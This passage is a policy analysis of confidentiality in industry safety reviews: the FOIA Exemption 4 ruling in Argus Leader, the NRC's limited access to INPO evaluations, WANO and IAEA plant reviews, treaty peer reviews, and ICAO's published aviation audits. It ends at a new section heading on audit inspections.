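The Supreme Court finally defined "confidential" in a case about food stamp data. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, the judge concluded that publishing the amounts could do the shops some competitive harm, but not *substantial* harm, and ordered their release. When the department did not appeal, a grocers' trade association did.

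In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled for the association by six votes to three. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" had meant "private" or "secret" when Congress passed the Act, and that no dictionary of the time mentioned competitive harm. The Court threw out the *National Parks* test. It called the 1992 ruling in the INPO case closer to the traditional meaning, but saw no good reason to give the same word two very different meanings depending on whether the information was volunteered. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information loses its protection if the government made no such promise.

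Breyer, by now a Supreme Court justice, dissented in part, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. They would have kept a requirement to show some harm. Fenster's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption* summarises their view that dropping this requirement goes against the Act's general purpose of broad disclosure.

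The table shows when commercial information counts as confidential under each of the three rulings.

| Ruling | Information given voluntarily | Information the agency required |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | Release would probably impair the government's access to information or cause substantial competitive harm | Same test, though impairment is harder to show |
| *Critical Mass* (1992) | The provider does not customarily publish it | *National Parks* test |
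| *Argus Leader* (2019) | The owner keeps it private and the government promised privacy; whether the promise is essential is open | Same test |

The NRC could probably still withhold INPO's event reports, as in 1992, because INPO keeps them private and the NRC has agreed to do the same. But it now matters much less whether the NRC compels operators to hand them over. Before 2019, keeping compelled reports secret would have required proof that disclosure would harm the operators' competitive position or the quality of the reports. Now even a compelled report can be confidential, as long as its owner keeps it private and the agency promises to do the same.

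The promise of confidentiality therefore matters more. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises that information loses its confidential character if the agency tells companies beforehand that it will publish the information. So the NRC could in principle require event reports and announce that they will be public. The same general rules would apply to an AI developer that gives test results to a federal agency, unless a disclosure statute sets different terms.

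When an agency has neither promised to keep records secret nor said it would publish them, the department recommends looking for an implied promise in its past conduct. A long history of protecting similar records can count as an assurance of privacy, while a history of releasing them normally counts against one. This extends to agencies the problem that Ginsburg identified in 1992, when a company's habit of secrecy could already help to justify more secrecy.

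A requirement to consider harm has partly returned through the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, which generally lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Castellano (2022), a guide to protecting business information under Exemption 4, lists the Act among the main recent changes to this area of law, alongside *Argus Leader* and a series of lower-court rulings. The Supreme Court did not apply this condition in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper's request was several years older than the Act. If someone asked for INPO's event reports today, the NRC would probably have to explain what harm it expected from releasing them. Depending on which harms judges accept, a court might again want to hear from the employees who talk to INPO.

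## What the US nuclear regulator sees and the public does not

INPO shares the event reports at issue in the Critical Mass lawsuit with the NRC, whose staff can also read INPO's evaluations of individual plants. Under NRC rules, staff don't keep copies of the evaluations, so the government has none that the public could request.

### Reading without keeping

INPO and the NRC set the terms of access in a memorandum of agreement, which they revise every few years. The appendixes to the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) give detailed rules. A December 2010 revision changed only the name of an INPO product, according to *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (Andersen 2010), but the version that took effect on 11 September 2013 may differ more. That version was still in use in 2019, according to an NRC memo on that year's coordination meeting with INPO (Cowdrey 2019). INPO's January 2025 summary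 of the agreement does not list reports on individual plants, though perhaps only because it is short.

Under the 2007 rules, INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors and certain NRC managers read evaluation reports at the plant. NRC managers can also read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta, to look for general patterns. The same rules apply to WANO's peer review reports. The table lists the rules for the main kinds of material. The row on the Nuclear Network, which plants use to share operating experience, comes from the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2019).

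| INPO material | What NRC staff get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of plants, including WANO peer reviews | May read them at the plant or in Atlanta | Nothing |
| Final reports on events and equipment failures | Copies on the NRC's internal network | Nothing |
| Operating experience reports on the Nuclear Network | No access | Nothing |
| Performance indicators for each plant | Selected results, mostly on request | Radiation exposure by plant, and broad industry results |
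| Monthly operating figures, including the reasons for shutdowns | A quarterly delivery | Whatever the NRC chooses to publish |
| Reports on the accreditation of training | May read them at the plant or in Atlanta | The standards, without the reports |

The Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency holds, so it matters whether the NRC receives a copy of a report or only reads it. In August 1990 the NRC told its staff not to take possession of INPO's evaluations, copy them for colleagues or use them as a basis for regulatory action, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

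The NRC's *Inspection Documents and Records* (2026) explains why such an instruction works. If an inspector prints a company's document or transcribes it into notes, the copy belongs to the NRC and anyone can request it. If the inspector reads it on the company's network without downloading it, the NRC does not possess it. Whether a document counts as an agency record also depends partly on how much the agency has relied on it. The ban on using evaluations for regulatory action may therefore help to keep them secret, as well as keeping the two organisations' work separate.

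In INPO's early years, the NRC held copies of some of the institute's plant evaluations. The NRC released evaluations of 13 plants, dated from 1981 to 1983, in response to a records request about INPO's dealings with the agency. They include reports on Hatch in Georgia (39 pages), Browns Ferry in Alabama (52 pages) and Fort St. Vrain in Colorado (35 pages). The NRC also released INPO's performance objectives and criteria for evaluating plants, a 103-page document marked up with changes as of August 1982. Outsiders can therefore compare INPO's criteria with its findings for a small group of plants in the years just after Three Mile Island.

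INPO documents are much harder to get now, as the NRC's answers to two requests for the same records show. In response to a 2008 request, the NRC withheld everything it could find and listed 13 records that it could not find. In its 2019 answer to the same requester, the NRC explained that its agreement with INPO gave its staff no access to the Nuclear Network reports or to reports by the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, part of the industry's research institute.

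They did find one INPO report, number 56-81, "Loss of Station and Reserve Auxiliary Power". Going by INPO's numbering, it dates from 1981. The NRC asked INPO whether it still considered the reports confidential. INPO said it did, and the NRC withheld in full every INPO report it had.

A 38-year-old account of a power failure seems unlikely to embarrass anyone enough to stop them talking to INPO, since most of the people involved in the 1981 event had probably retired by 2019. In its letter, the NRC did not name any harm it expected from release, although a 2016 law generally requires agencies to foresee one before they withhold a record. INPO might argue that employees need to know the promise of secrecy is permanent. That concern is reasonable for a report from the previous year, but weaker for one this old.

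### When INPO has to report a hazard

The agreement is vaguer about what INPO must do if it discovers something dangerous. INPO and the NRC may each withhold fragmentary or privileged information. Once either has verified such information and found it important to significant safety conclusions, it should take "appropriate and timely steps" to lift the restriction. Their staff also hold regular conference calls, in which INPO tells the NRC about events it considers significant and the reports it is preparing.

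The 2007 text is not legally binding, sets no deadline for any of this, and calls only for "best efforts". The version that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO signed in 1988 also called for "a reasonable degree of care" in making sure that significant safety information reached the other party in time, but the 2007 text omits that phrase.

NRC rules require the company that owns a plant to report shutdowns, deviations from the plant's technical specifications and similar events, and the agency makes these reports public. INPO has no such legal duty, as the NRC told a correspondent in 1990. If INPO's reviewers find a reportable problem, they tell the plant, and the plant must tell the NRC. The resident inspector, an NRC employee based at the plant, then reads INPO's report and checks that the company reported the problem.

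Mandatory reporting should work well for a broken valve, but it may work less well for the kind of problem INPO is best at finding, such as a crew that handles simulated emergencies badly, because the crew may not have broken any rule that requires a report. An NRC inspector who reads about the crew can still act. According to GAO, the procedure in 1990 was for the inspector or their supervisor, with the agreement of the head of the regional office, to ask the company what it was doing about any finding that could substantially affect safety in the short term. But the NRC did not normally track INPO's findings or the repairs that followed, and the 2007 agreement limits it to pursuing significant safety problems that it has no other reasonable way to deal with.

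The agreement also gives companies a reason to be open with INPO that doesn't depend on secrecy. When an INPO evaluation leads a company to discover that it has broken a federal rule, the NRC treats the company as having found the violation itself, and regulators generally go easier on companies that do. In the candour model, this reduces the loss a company suffers when a problem comes out, whereas confidentiality reduces the chance that it comes out. If the NRC strengthened this protection, INPO might be able to publish more without making people afraid to speak openly.

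### The 1991 audit and the missing notices

Two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, prompted GAO's review because they were worried that the NRC was substituting INPO's work for its own. The auditors searched the NRC's files of INPO documents and interviewed officials at both organizations between June 1990 and February 1991. They found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of doing its own inspections. NRC staff said they would use the reports in "rare instances" but could not give an example.

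The NRC had cut inspections because of INPO before, however. In the years after Three Mile Island, the NRC sent teams of experienced inspectors to examine how plants were managed, visiting three plants in fiscal year 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. INPO then started its own evaluations. Some NRC inspectors went along and thought these were similar to the NRC's but more comprehensive. In 1982 the NRC reduced its own visits to between three and six a year, "in recognition that similar evaluations" were under way. The NRC also carried out about 6,000 routine inspections a year, so the cut left most of its oversight in place. But the visits had also been one of its ways of judging how effective INPO was.

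The agency later abandoned these inspections for a different reason. A series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the feedwater system at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, even though one of the teams had inspected the plant in 1984. The NRC concluded that it needed to look harder at hardware, and began examining individual safety systems in depth, from design to testing. INPO's evaluations also looked at how a plant was run, so they may have tended to miss the same problems, which would make it risky to substitute them for the NRC's inspections.

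GAO found that secrecy had reduced what the public could learn. When the NRC discovers a problem that could affect several plants, it can send the industry an information notice, which it also publishes. It issued about 90 a year at the time. In about 12 cases over two years, staff saw a need for a notice but did not issue one because INPO had already warned the industry in a confidential report. The public therefore missed about one in sixteen of the notices that staff had thought worthwhile.

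One of the dropped notices was about a type of relief valve that had been set wrongly at three plants, which could disable a safety system and make it harder to shut the reactor down safely. Another was about the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where poor drainage caused an electrical fault in June 1989. While looking for the fault, a maintenance crew put a jumper cable in the wrong place and cut power to two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor. The operators had to shut the reactor down. INPO sent its members a report in September, and the NRC shelved the notice its staff had started drafting.

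The NRC's staff saw the duplicate notices as wasted effort, and for the plants they probably were. The public could still read the companies' own event reports, which contained much of the factual detail. A resident of North Carolina could have found out that Brunswick had lost two pumps. But the public did not get the NRC's judgement that the same thing could happen elsewhere, and someone living near a different plant with the same maintenance problem would have had no reason to read Brunswick's report.

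The agency might also skip its own notice if a company that builds reactors had already alerted the industry, but it published every such report it received. It did not publish INPO's reports because it had promised to keep INPO's documents secret. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out. The 2007 agreement only partly does this. The NRC cannot decide against a notice solely because INPO has covered the issue, but it can still consider INPO's coverage. A count of notices dropped since then would show how much difference the change made, and the NRC could publish one without revealing anything in INPO's reports.

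Secrecy also made it hard for the public to take part in licensing, because opponents of a new plant couldn't raise problems they had never heard of. They could contest specific safety issues before a board of NRC judges, but the company had to disclose an INPO report only if it was relevant to one of those issues. NRC staff told GAO that they knew of no case where an issue covered by an INPO report had come up.

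In 1990, citizens' groups obtained INPO's reports on the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. Campaigners against another reactor said in a letter, held in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the reports revealed "a litany of problems never before documented" that the NRC had not dealt with in licensing the plant. A House subcommittee complained that the NRC had granted Seabrook a full-power licence without first reviewing certain INPO reports.

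The NRC replied that its own evaluations of the plant and INPO's were "generally compatible". It argued that staff did not need to read every INPO document, because companies already had to report serious problems. A few months later it decided that reading them would be prudent, and told its senior resident inspectors to read every evaluation promptly. The change made sense whether or not the campaigners were right about Seabrook. It came after Congress had complained and the reports had reached people outside the industry.

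### Public Citizen's 56 reports

Public Citizen tried to show on a larger scale that the NRC's public reports left things out. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group's Critical Mass project compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's periodic performance ratings of the same plants. The project concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues raised in all eight of the areas INPO evaluated. It accused the agency of "abandoning tough regulation" and shielding the industry's self-evaluations from scrutiny. This comparison is almost certainly the one the Los Angeles Times covered. The Energy Daily article dates from December 1993, going by its issue number.

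The NRC told that newspaper that INPO's scope is wider than its own. It is not established what INPO said about the comparison. Two years earlier, it had told GAO that publishing its reports would be counterproductive because they concentrate on where a plant falls short of excellence. It argued that a company facing public criticism would become defensive and concentrate on meeting the legal requirements instead of trying to exceed them. Unlike the candour argument, this one would apply even if staff kept telling reviewers everything. If every shortfall from an ideal standard made headlines, companies would probably want INPO to adopt an easier one.

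Both replies are fair, and Public Citizen's method has a bigger problem. The NRC had told its staff not to normally refer to or track INPO's findings. Its public assessments could therefore have omitted a problem because the inspectors had missed it, had considered it minor, or had read about it only in INPO's report. Comparing the two sets of documents cannot show which explanation applies. Someone would need to take the most serious INPO findings and ask what the inspectors at each plant knew and did about them.

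The comparison is stronger evidence about what the public could learn than about what the inspectors knew. A reader of the NRC's assessments would not have found the problems, whether or not the inspectors knew about them.

### Did the plants get better?

The case for INPO rests largely on what happened to American plants after 1979. Camacho notes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since then. This is good evidence against a meltdown risk as high as 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, but serious accidents are so rare that it does little to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. The United States has had roughly 100 reactors for about 45 years, or 4,500 reactor-years. The chance of no meltdown over that period would be about 1 percent at the highest of these risks, 64 percent at the middle one and 96 percent at the lowest.

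Unplanned shutdowns happen often enough to be more informative, and they are relevant to safety because each one depends on equipment and operators responding correctly. Camacho describes a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects on the country's reactors. It found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when the aim was safety and not efficiency. This fits what INPO's members believe and is plausible, since plants that learn from each other's breakdowns should have fewer of them.

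A model of this kind depends on its assumptions about what plants would have done without INPO, and plants had other reasons to improve. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A company that wanted to avoid that cost would have worked on reliability anyway, though perhaps less effectively.

Even if INPO caused all of the improvement, that would not show that its secrecy helped. The improvement may have come from event reports, training and pressure from fellow members. Researchers can't compare American plants that had secret reviews with similar plants that had public ones, because INPO has applied much the same confidentiality rules to every plant.

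Two exceptions to this confidentiality could help test whether publication discourages candour. The NRC released early evaluations of some plants, and the Tennessee Valley Authority's federal ownership makes its INPO documents easier to request. If publication does discourage candour, INPO's later reports on the first group should have become vaguer than its reports on other plants, and TVA staff should have been more guarded with reviewers than staff elsewhere. Neither test would be conclusive, because the first covers only 13 plants and the second a single owner with its own history. But INPO has the reports it would need to try both, and could publish the results without publishing the reports.

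The NRC relies on INPO most openly for training. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency has "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak" over training programmes for operations and maintenance. Under the 2007 agreement, INPO manages the accreditation of these programmes, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, whose name suggests independence, decides whether to grant, renew or withdraw it. The NRC nominates some of the board's voting members, who cannot be NRC staff, and sends observers to some meetings but not to the private deliberations. The NRC also runs its own licensing exams for reactor operators, which let it check whether the accredited training works.

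Trusting INPO's accreditation of training is better than trusting its evaluations of whole plants, because bad training should show up in exam results, whatever the accreditation reports contain. No exam covers a plant's overall management, so the NRC has to form its own view through inspections.

### Fewer inspections and hesitant newcomers

The NRC is now cutting back those inspections. In February 2026 its executive director for operations asked the commissioners to approve changes to the basic set of inspections that every plant receives and to how the agency screens inspection findings (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). Both proposals followed a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, and aimed at greater efficiency. The NRC then combined or ended several inspection procedures, with the new ones due to apply from 1 July 2026. It merged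 the separate procedures for flood protection, maintenance and plant modifications into others.

When the NRC proposed an earlier round of cuts, Gunter (2019) already feared that INPO would quietly take over what the agency gave up, without creating public records. Gunter noted that industry watchdogs call INPO "the shadow regulator".

That goes further than the evidence. Merging two procedures can save an inspector's time without missing anything, and the NRC has only ever inspected a small sample of what plants do. It is more worrying that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, justifies many of the plans by citing the industry's safety culture. The public can check that culture only through the NRC's inspections and the data that companies must report, because the most detailed evidence is in INPO's confidential files. Fewer inspections would also make it harder for the NRC to check INPO, because the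 agency would have fewer results of its own to compare with INPO's. The NRC's 1990 procedures called for resident inspectors to make that comparison.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is more open about safety reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) than about INPO's. Under the NRC's inspection manual, plants that host an IAEA review can get a one-time reduction of 25 or 50 percent in certain inspections, and regional staff must make sure the review's report is public. The NRC's 2007 agreement with INPO contains only a general intention to recognise INPO's evaluations and minimise duplicate inspections, so people living near a plant cannot read an INPO review that earned it fewer inspections.

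INPO's influence also depends on companies joining, and some of the newest are unsure whether they will. Nine companies were taking part in a federal pilot programme that aimed to have advanced reactors sustaining fission by 4 July 2026. When Camacho wrote in April, only one of them, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy would not commit to joining but said they might.

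Their hesitation is partly reasonable. INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors with hundreds of staff, and several of these companies plan much smaller ones. Many are still years from generating electricity. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Morris, however, said newcomers tend to regard INPO as more red tape because they haven't seen how it improves reliability.

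INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and invited newcomers onto a committee that advises it on new plants. Place says INPO has talked to most of the front-runners. Many developers now want to own and run their reactors instead of selling them to utilities. They will need to train operators, and some are asking INPO for help. Insurers may be more persuasive, because they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

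## International reviews that publish some findings

Some safety reviews become public, even in nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lifts the restriction on its plant reviews after 90 days unless the host country objects. Governments publish some of the reports they write for one another under a nuclear safety treaty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes scores for how well almost every country supervises its aviation. The table compares these arrangements with WANO's.

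| Arrangement | What goes in | Who controls publication | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANO peer reviews | Interviews, observation and documents at a plant | WANO and its members | No plant report or rating |
| IAEA plant reviews | Much the same, at a government's request | The host country, which can object | The report, unless the host objects |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | National reports, with written questions and answers | Each government, for its own papers (as of 2010) | A summary of each meeting, plus whatever governments post |
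| ICAO safety audits | A government's laws, staffing, procedures and records | ICAO's member states, which agreed to publish | Scores by country, and the names of countries with serious unresolved problems |

### WANO's president and the call to publish

In June 2012, 15 months after Fukushima, WANO's then president, Vladimir Asmolov, argued at a Russian industry conference that WANO should release its peer reviews to the public. Nuclear Engineering International asked Jacques Regaldo, WANO's incoming chairman, about the idea in 2013. Regaldo replied that it would not happen any time soon, because "people say things differently when they know what they say is public". He added that confidentiality builds trust among members.

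Regaldo cited no evidence for this, but he had run two French nuclear plants and probably knew how staff behave around reviewers. WANO had also just reviewed its own London office and regional centres for the first time, and his refusal to release those results is harder to defend. People who cannot read the plant reviews have to rely on the reviewers being competent and consistent, so this was the review they most needed to see. Regaldo did disclose one of its conclusions in the same interview, that WANO had to double its staff to meet its goals. Nothing suggests that this disclosure made anyone at WANO less frank.

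In October 2011 WANO's members approved reforms meant to make it "more effective, credible, efficient and visible", according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. They agreed to more frequent reviews, reviews of company headquarters and more attention to emergency preparedness, but the announced reforms did not include publishing any reviews. WANO thought the public would have more confidence just from knowing that an industry body was working on high standards.

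A 2018 account of the reforms in Nuclear Plant Journal defines the promised "visibility" as telling outsiders about WANO's mission, and "transparency" as sharing information within the membership. By then WANO had also begun to give each plant a numerical safety rating, which it reports to chief executives in confidence. The reforms therefore gave members more information about plants but gave the public almost none.

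Between 2024 and 2026, WANO does not appear to have changed what it releases to the public, though other operators may now see more on its members' website. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an agreement signed in September 2012 allowed the IAEA and WANO to exchange information that the public cannot see.

According to Regaldo, some reactors used to report no events to WANO, although members together reported several hundred a year. By 2013 there were no such "silent units" left. This complicates the case for secrecy, because WANO's confidentiality rules presumably applied in the silent years too, so something else must have led those operators to start reporting.

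### Plant reviews with a 90-day delay

The IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) do work similar to that of WANO's reviewers. They record observations on site, discuss them with plant staff, and give the plant their working notes as a preliminary report. The team leader then writes an official report from the notes. It lists recommendations for improvements the plant should make, suggestions for optional ones, and good practices that others could copy.

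IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* explains who can read a mission's report. The plant and its regulator comment on a draft. For 90 days, the final report goes only to the IAEA, the plant's owner and the regulator. The restriction then ends unless the host country requests otherwise, and many hosts post the report on their own websites. About 18 months after the review, three to five team members return to check progress. Their follow-up report covers every recommendation and suggestion and falls under the same publication rule, so outsiders can often learn whether a plant fixed its problems. INPO and WANO also make follow-up visits but keep the results confidential.

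The format requires the team to write down faults, so a published report cannot easily consist only of praise. But World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* explains that OSART teams do not try to evaluate a plant's overall safety performance. A neighbour who reads the report can learn what needs fixing but not how the plant compares with others. INPO's and WANO's grades would show this. Comments on the draft may also soften the wording, and comparing drafts with final reports would show how often this happens.

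Reports are published unless the host government objects, and it is not established how many governments do. The IAEA had carried out 213 missions by May 2022, but its online calendar offers downloads for only some of them. It had one for the Kalinin plant in Russia and one for Bugey in France, but none for follow-up visits to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan and Borssele in the Netherlands. A missing download does not prove that the host objected, since the 90 days may not have passed or the plant may have posted the report itself. The IAEA could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the number of objections.

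The bigger weakness is that a government must request an OSART review, whereas WANO's members have to accept theirs. A company that expects a bad report can encourage its government not to request one. The published reports may therefore come disproportionately from plants that were confident of doing well.

### Governments that question one another

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a treaty under which governments review each other's nuclear programmes. Every three years, each government writes a report on how it meets its obligations, the others send written questions, and they all meet to discuss the answers. For the 2008 meeting, governments prepared more than 4,000 questions and answered almost all of them.

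GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 review of the treaty, found that the public could see only a summary of each meeting unless a government chose to release its own papers. The IAEA ran a public website where governments could post them, and GAO counted how many did.

| Review meeting | Governments due to report | Posted their report | Posted their answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 46 | 23 | 3 |
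| 2002 | 53 | 28 | 11 |
| 2005 | 55 | 30 | 6 |
| 2008 | 60 | 26 | 5 |

In 1999 American regulators told GAO that the treaty provided for less openness than they would prefer, but that they expected more information to become public over time. The number of published reports grew for a few years. Then eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and Belgium, did not post their 2008 reports after posting their 2005 ones. India and Pakistan posted theirs for the first time. Meanwhile, almost every government was sharing its report with the others on a members-only site.

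Some of the papers were probably missing because of an oversight. The United States had not posted its answers on the IAEA's site since 2002, although the NRC said it had always posted them on its own. GAO's auditors pointed this out on 15 March 2010, and two days later the NRC told them the answers were on the IAEA's site. A rule like OSART's, with publication as the default, would have avoided the problem without forcing disclosure.

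About two-thirds of the governments that answered GAO's survey thought the public probably or definitely should not watch the review meetings. Some told GAO that confidentiality had made their national reports more comprehensive. But most also wanted the public to see more of the results. These views are consistent, because people can argue freely in private and still publish their conclusions. French officials suggested opening the first and last sessions to the media, and a Norwegian official wanted to admit some non-governmental organisations as observers.

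GAO also asked how effective the process was at encouraging governments to describe and acknowledge their problems. Of 32 respondents, 13 thought it was very effective and 17 somewhat effective. These results are encouraging, but the respondents were partly judging their own honesty.

GAO recommended that American officials press other countries to publish. It later counted the advice as followed because officials had tried several times and a working group had agreed that the 2014 review meeting could consider transparency proposals. It is not established how many governments publish now. The United States still does, though the NRC dated its formal edition of the latest report May 2026, the month after the meeting it was for. Unless a copy was online earlier, American readers got it too late to suggest questions to other governments.

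### What moved aviation states to publish

ICAO audits governments, not airlines. Its auditors ask, among other things, whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working licensing system. The score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. When the audits began in 1999, ICAO gave other governments a summary of the results but would not give the results to the public, although a government could release its own. In November 2004 ICAO's Air Navigation Commission rejected a proposal to name 36 countries that had made little progress in fixing their problems, according to Rosenkrans's *Leading a Quest for Transparency* (2007).

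This changed at a conference in Montreal in March 2006. Six African countries, Panama and Cuba argued that governments should share the results with one another but keep them from the public, because publication could hurt their airlines and tourism. FlightGlobal (2006) reported that during a break for informal talks, Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's council, offered countries two years to bring their systems up to standard before publication. He said that 24 countries had already agreed to publish, and that a colleague was waiting in his office for the rest to sign. Within half an hour, countries that had just opposed publication were supporting it, and many were asking for money to make improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission then announced that they would fund these improvements only in countries that signed.

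The conference also agreed that ICAO would post the names of countries refusing full transparency by 23 March 2008, FlightGlobal reported. About 70 countries had consented by the end of the conference, according to ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006). Rosenkrans counted 87 of 189 by the end of the year. The total had passed 140 when FlightGlobal's *ICAO publishes safety 'white-list' of aviation states* appeared, and by mid-2008 every member had agreed.

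The speed of the change suggests that the grace period, the money and the threat of being named mattered more than the principle of openness. These three arrived almost together, so nobody can say which of them mattered most. Kotaite (2006), in *'No Room for Complacency'*, presented the change as a positive response to a call for greater openness, which was partly true. Bill Voss, who ran ICAO's air navigation bureau, complained that secrecy "hides the heroes", such as Tanzania and Cape Verde, which had improved their systems enormously at little cost.

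The objections in Montreal, as FlightGlobal reported them, were about lost business. Nobody claimed that auditors would learn less, which is the main argument for WANO's secrecy. Time and money could therefore win over governments, but they would not address a plant manager's concern that staff will stop talking to reviewers.

### Everyone published, but most published a chart

Countries also agreed to publish more readily because they could choose how much to reveal. Each could post either its full audit report or a one-page chart rating eight parts of its system from 1 to 10. AeroSafety World (2008) found results from the new round of audits for 28 countries that July. Half had posted the full report and half only the chart. Another 47 had chosen to post the chart once it was ready. Australia, France and the United Kingdom were among them, although all three had released a full summary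 report of their previous audit.

The full reports averaged 152 pages and bluntly described basic failings that ICAO's auditors found in rich countries as well as poor ones. Canada, Italy, New Zealand and four others had a policy of telling ICAO where their rules departed from international standards, but no systematic way of finding those departures. Belgium, Norway and three others had not reported accidents and incidents to ICAO properly. Indonesia's report ran to 272 pages, and the auditors judged that the country lacked 45 percent of what a good system needs, against an average of 40 percent. Published reports can evidently contain findings that embarrass a government, but these were abridged versions of confidential reports, and the public could not see what ICAO had removed.

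Anyone can now compare countries' scores online through ICAO's *USOAP Results*. Since January 2014, according to ICAO's *Safety Monitoring*, the public has also been able to see which countries have an unresolved "significant safety concern". This means that a government is letting an airline, airport or other operator work without meeting minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. Only the country concerned and other governments receive the technical details. At the end of 2024 there were nine such concerns, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe, according to ICAO (2025).

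Publishing a safety concern doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed quickly. In December 2012, ICAO identified a significant safety concern about how Haiti certified its airlines. The concern was on ICAO's public website for more than five years before ICAO announced in October 2019 that Haiti had resolved it (*Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)*, 2019). Haiti may have lacked the money and staff to fix the problem sooner.

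A score can also be hard to interpret without its report. AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit* reports that Canada's score fell from 95 out of 100 in 2005 to 64 in a later audit. Canadian airlines replied that the audit covered government oversight, not the safety of their aircraft. That is a fair description of what ICAO audits, but the 31-point drop still needs explaining. In 2008 Canada was one of the 14 countries to post a full report, but the report on the later audit was confidential, so the public could not use it to check the airlines' response.

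### Evidence on candour

Nobody appears to have measured whether publication made any of these reviews less candid. Aviation audits would be a poor test, because an auditor can establish that a law does not exist or that an inspector's job is vacant without anyone admitting it.

ICAO's audits offer some evidence on whether publicity makes governments avoid scrutiny. ICAO also audits airport and airline security, and keeps those results on a website that only governments can use, partly to keep them from attackers. From 2022 to 2024 it carried out 97 activities under the safety programme and 114 under the security programme. Governments postponed 10 safety activities and 34 security activities. If fear of publication were causing the delays, the safety programme should have had more of them. The comparison is rough, because the totals include workshops and training, and because ICAO publishes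 a bulletin twice a year naming the countries that postpone safety audits.

The security programme also shows that governments can be moved to act by what other governments will see. Governments dealt with 17 potential security concerns before ICAO posted them on the restricted site. ICAO identified ten concerns in the same period, so many countries apparently preferred to fix a problem before their peers could read about it. The same pressure works on chief executives at INPO without publicity.

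The best way to test whether publicity silences staff at nuclear plants would be to compare OSART and WANO reports on the same plant from about the same time. Both reports should include problems that reviewers can see, such as a rusted pipe, but skipped checks and bullying managers usually come to light because somebody talks. If publicity silences staff, the OSART reports should contain noticeably fewer problems of this second kind. Comparing the total number of findings would not work, because WANO judges plants against excellence and the IAEA against its own safety standards. The 2012 agreement was meant partly to coordinate the two sets of reviews, so the IAEA and WANO may already be able to make this comparison. They could publish the result without naming any plants.

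## Partial disclosure in auditing, banking and aviation

The international reviews mostly leave governments to decide how much of their results to publish. In three American industries, regulators follow standing rules instead. Inspectors of audit firms publish the faults they find in individual audits but withhold criticism of how the firm manages its work. Bank examiners keep their ratings secret, but the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes the results of stress tests that estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession. NASA collects reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, removes the names and publishes the lessons.

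| | Audit inspections | Bank supervision | Aviation reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Files and interviews from audits that inspectors choose | Examiners' access to a bank's books, managers and controls | Reports that people in aviation volunteer |
| Held back | Clients' names, and criticism of the firm's quality controls | Ratings and most findings | Names and identifying details |
| Published | Deficiencies, firm by firm | Stress-test results and formal orders | A database, a newsletter and safety alerts |
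| Trigger for wider release | The firm does not fix its quality controls within 12 months | Examiners issue a formal order, or the bank fails | None |
| Results | Deficiency rates have fallen, for disputed reasons | Investors learn how much capital a bank is short of | More than 2.3 million reports |
| Known failure | KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits due for inspection | Silicon Valley Bank collapsed with 31 findings open | Totals cannot show whether flying is getting safer |

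### How audit inspectors divide their findings

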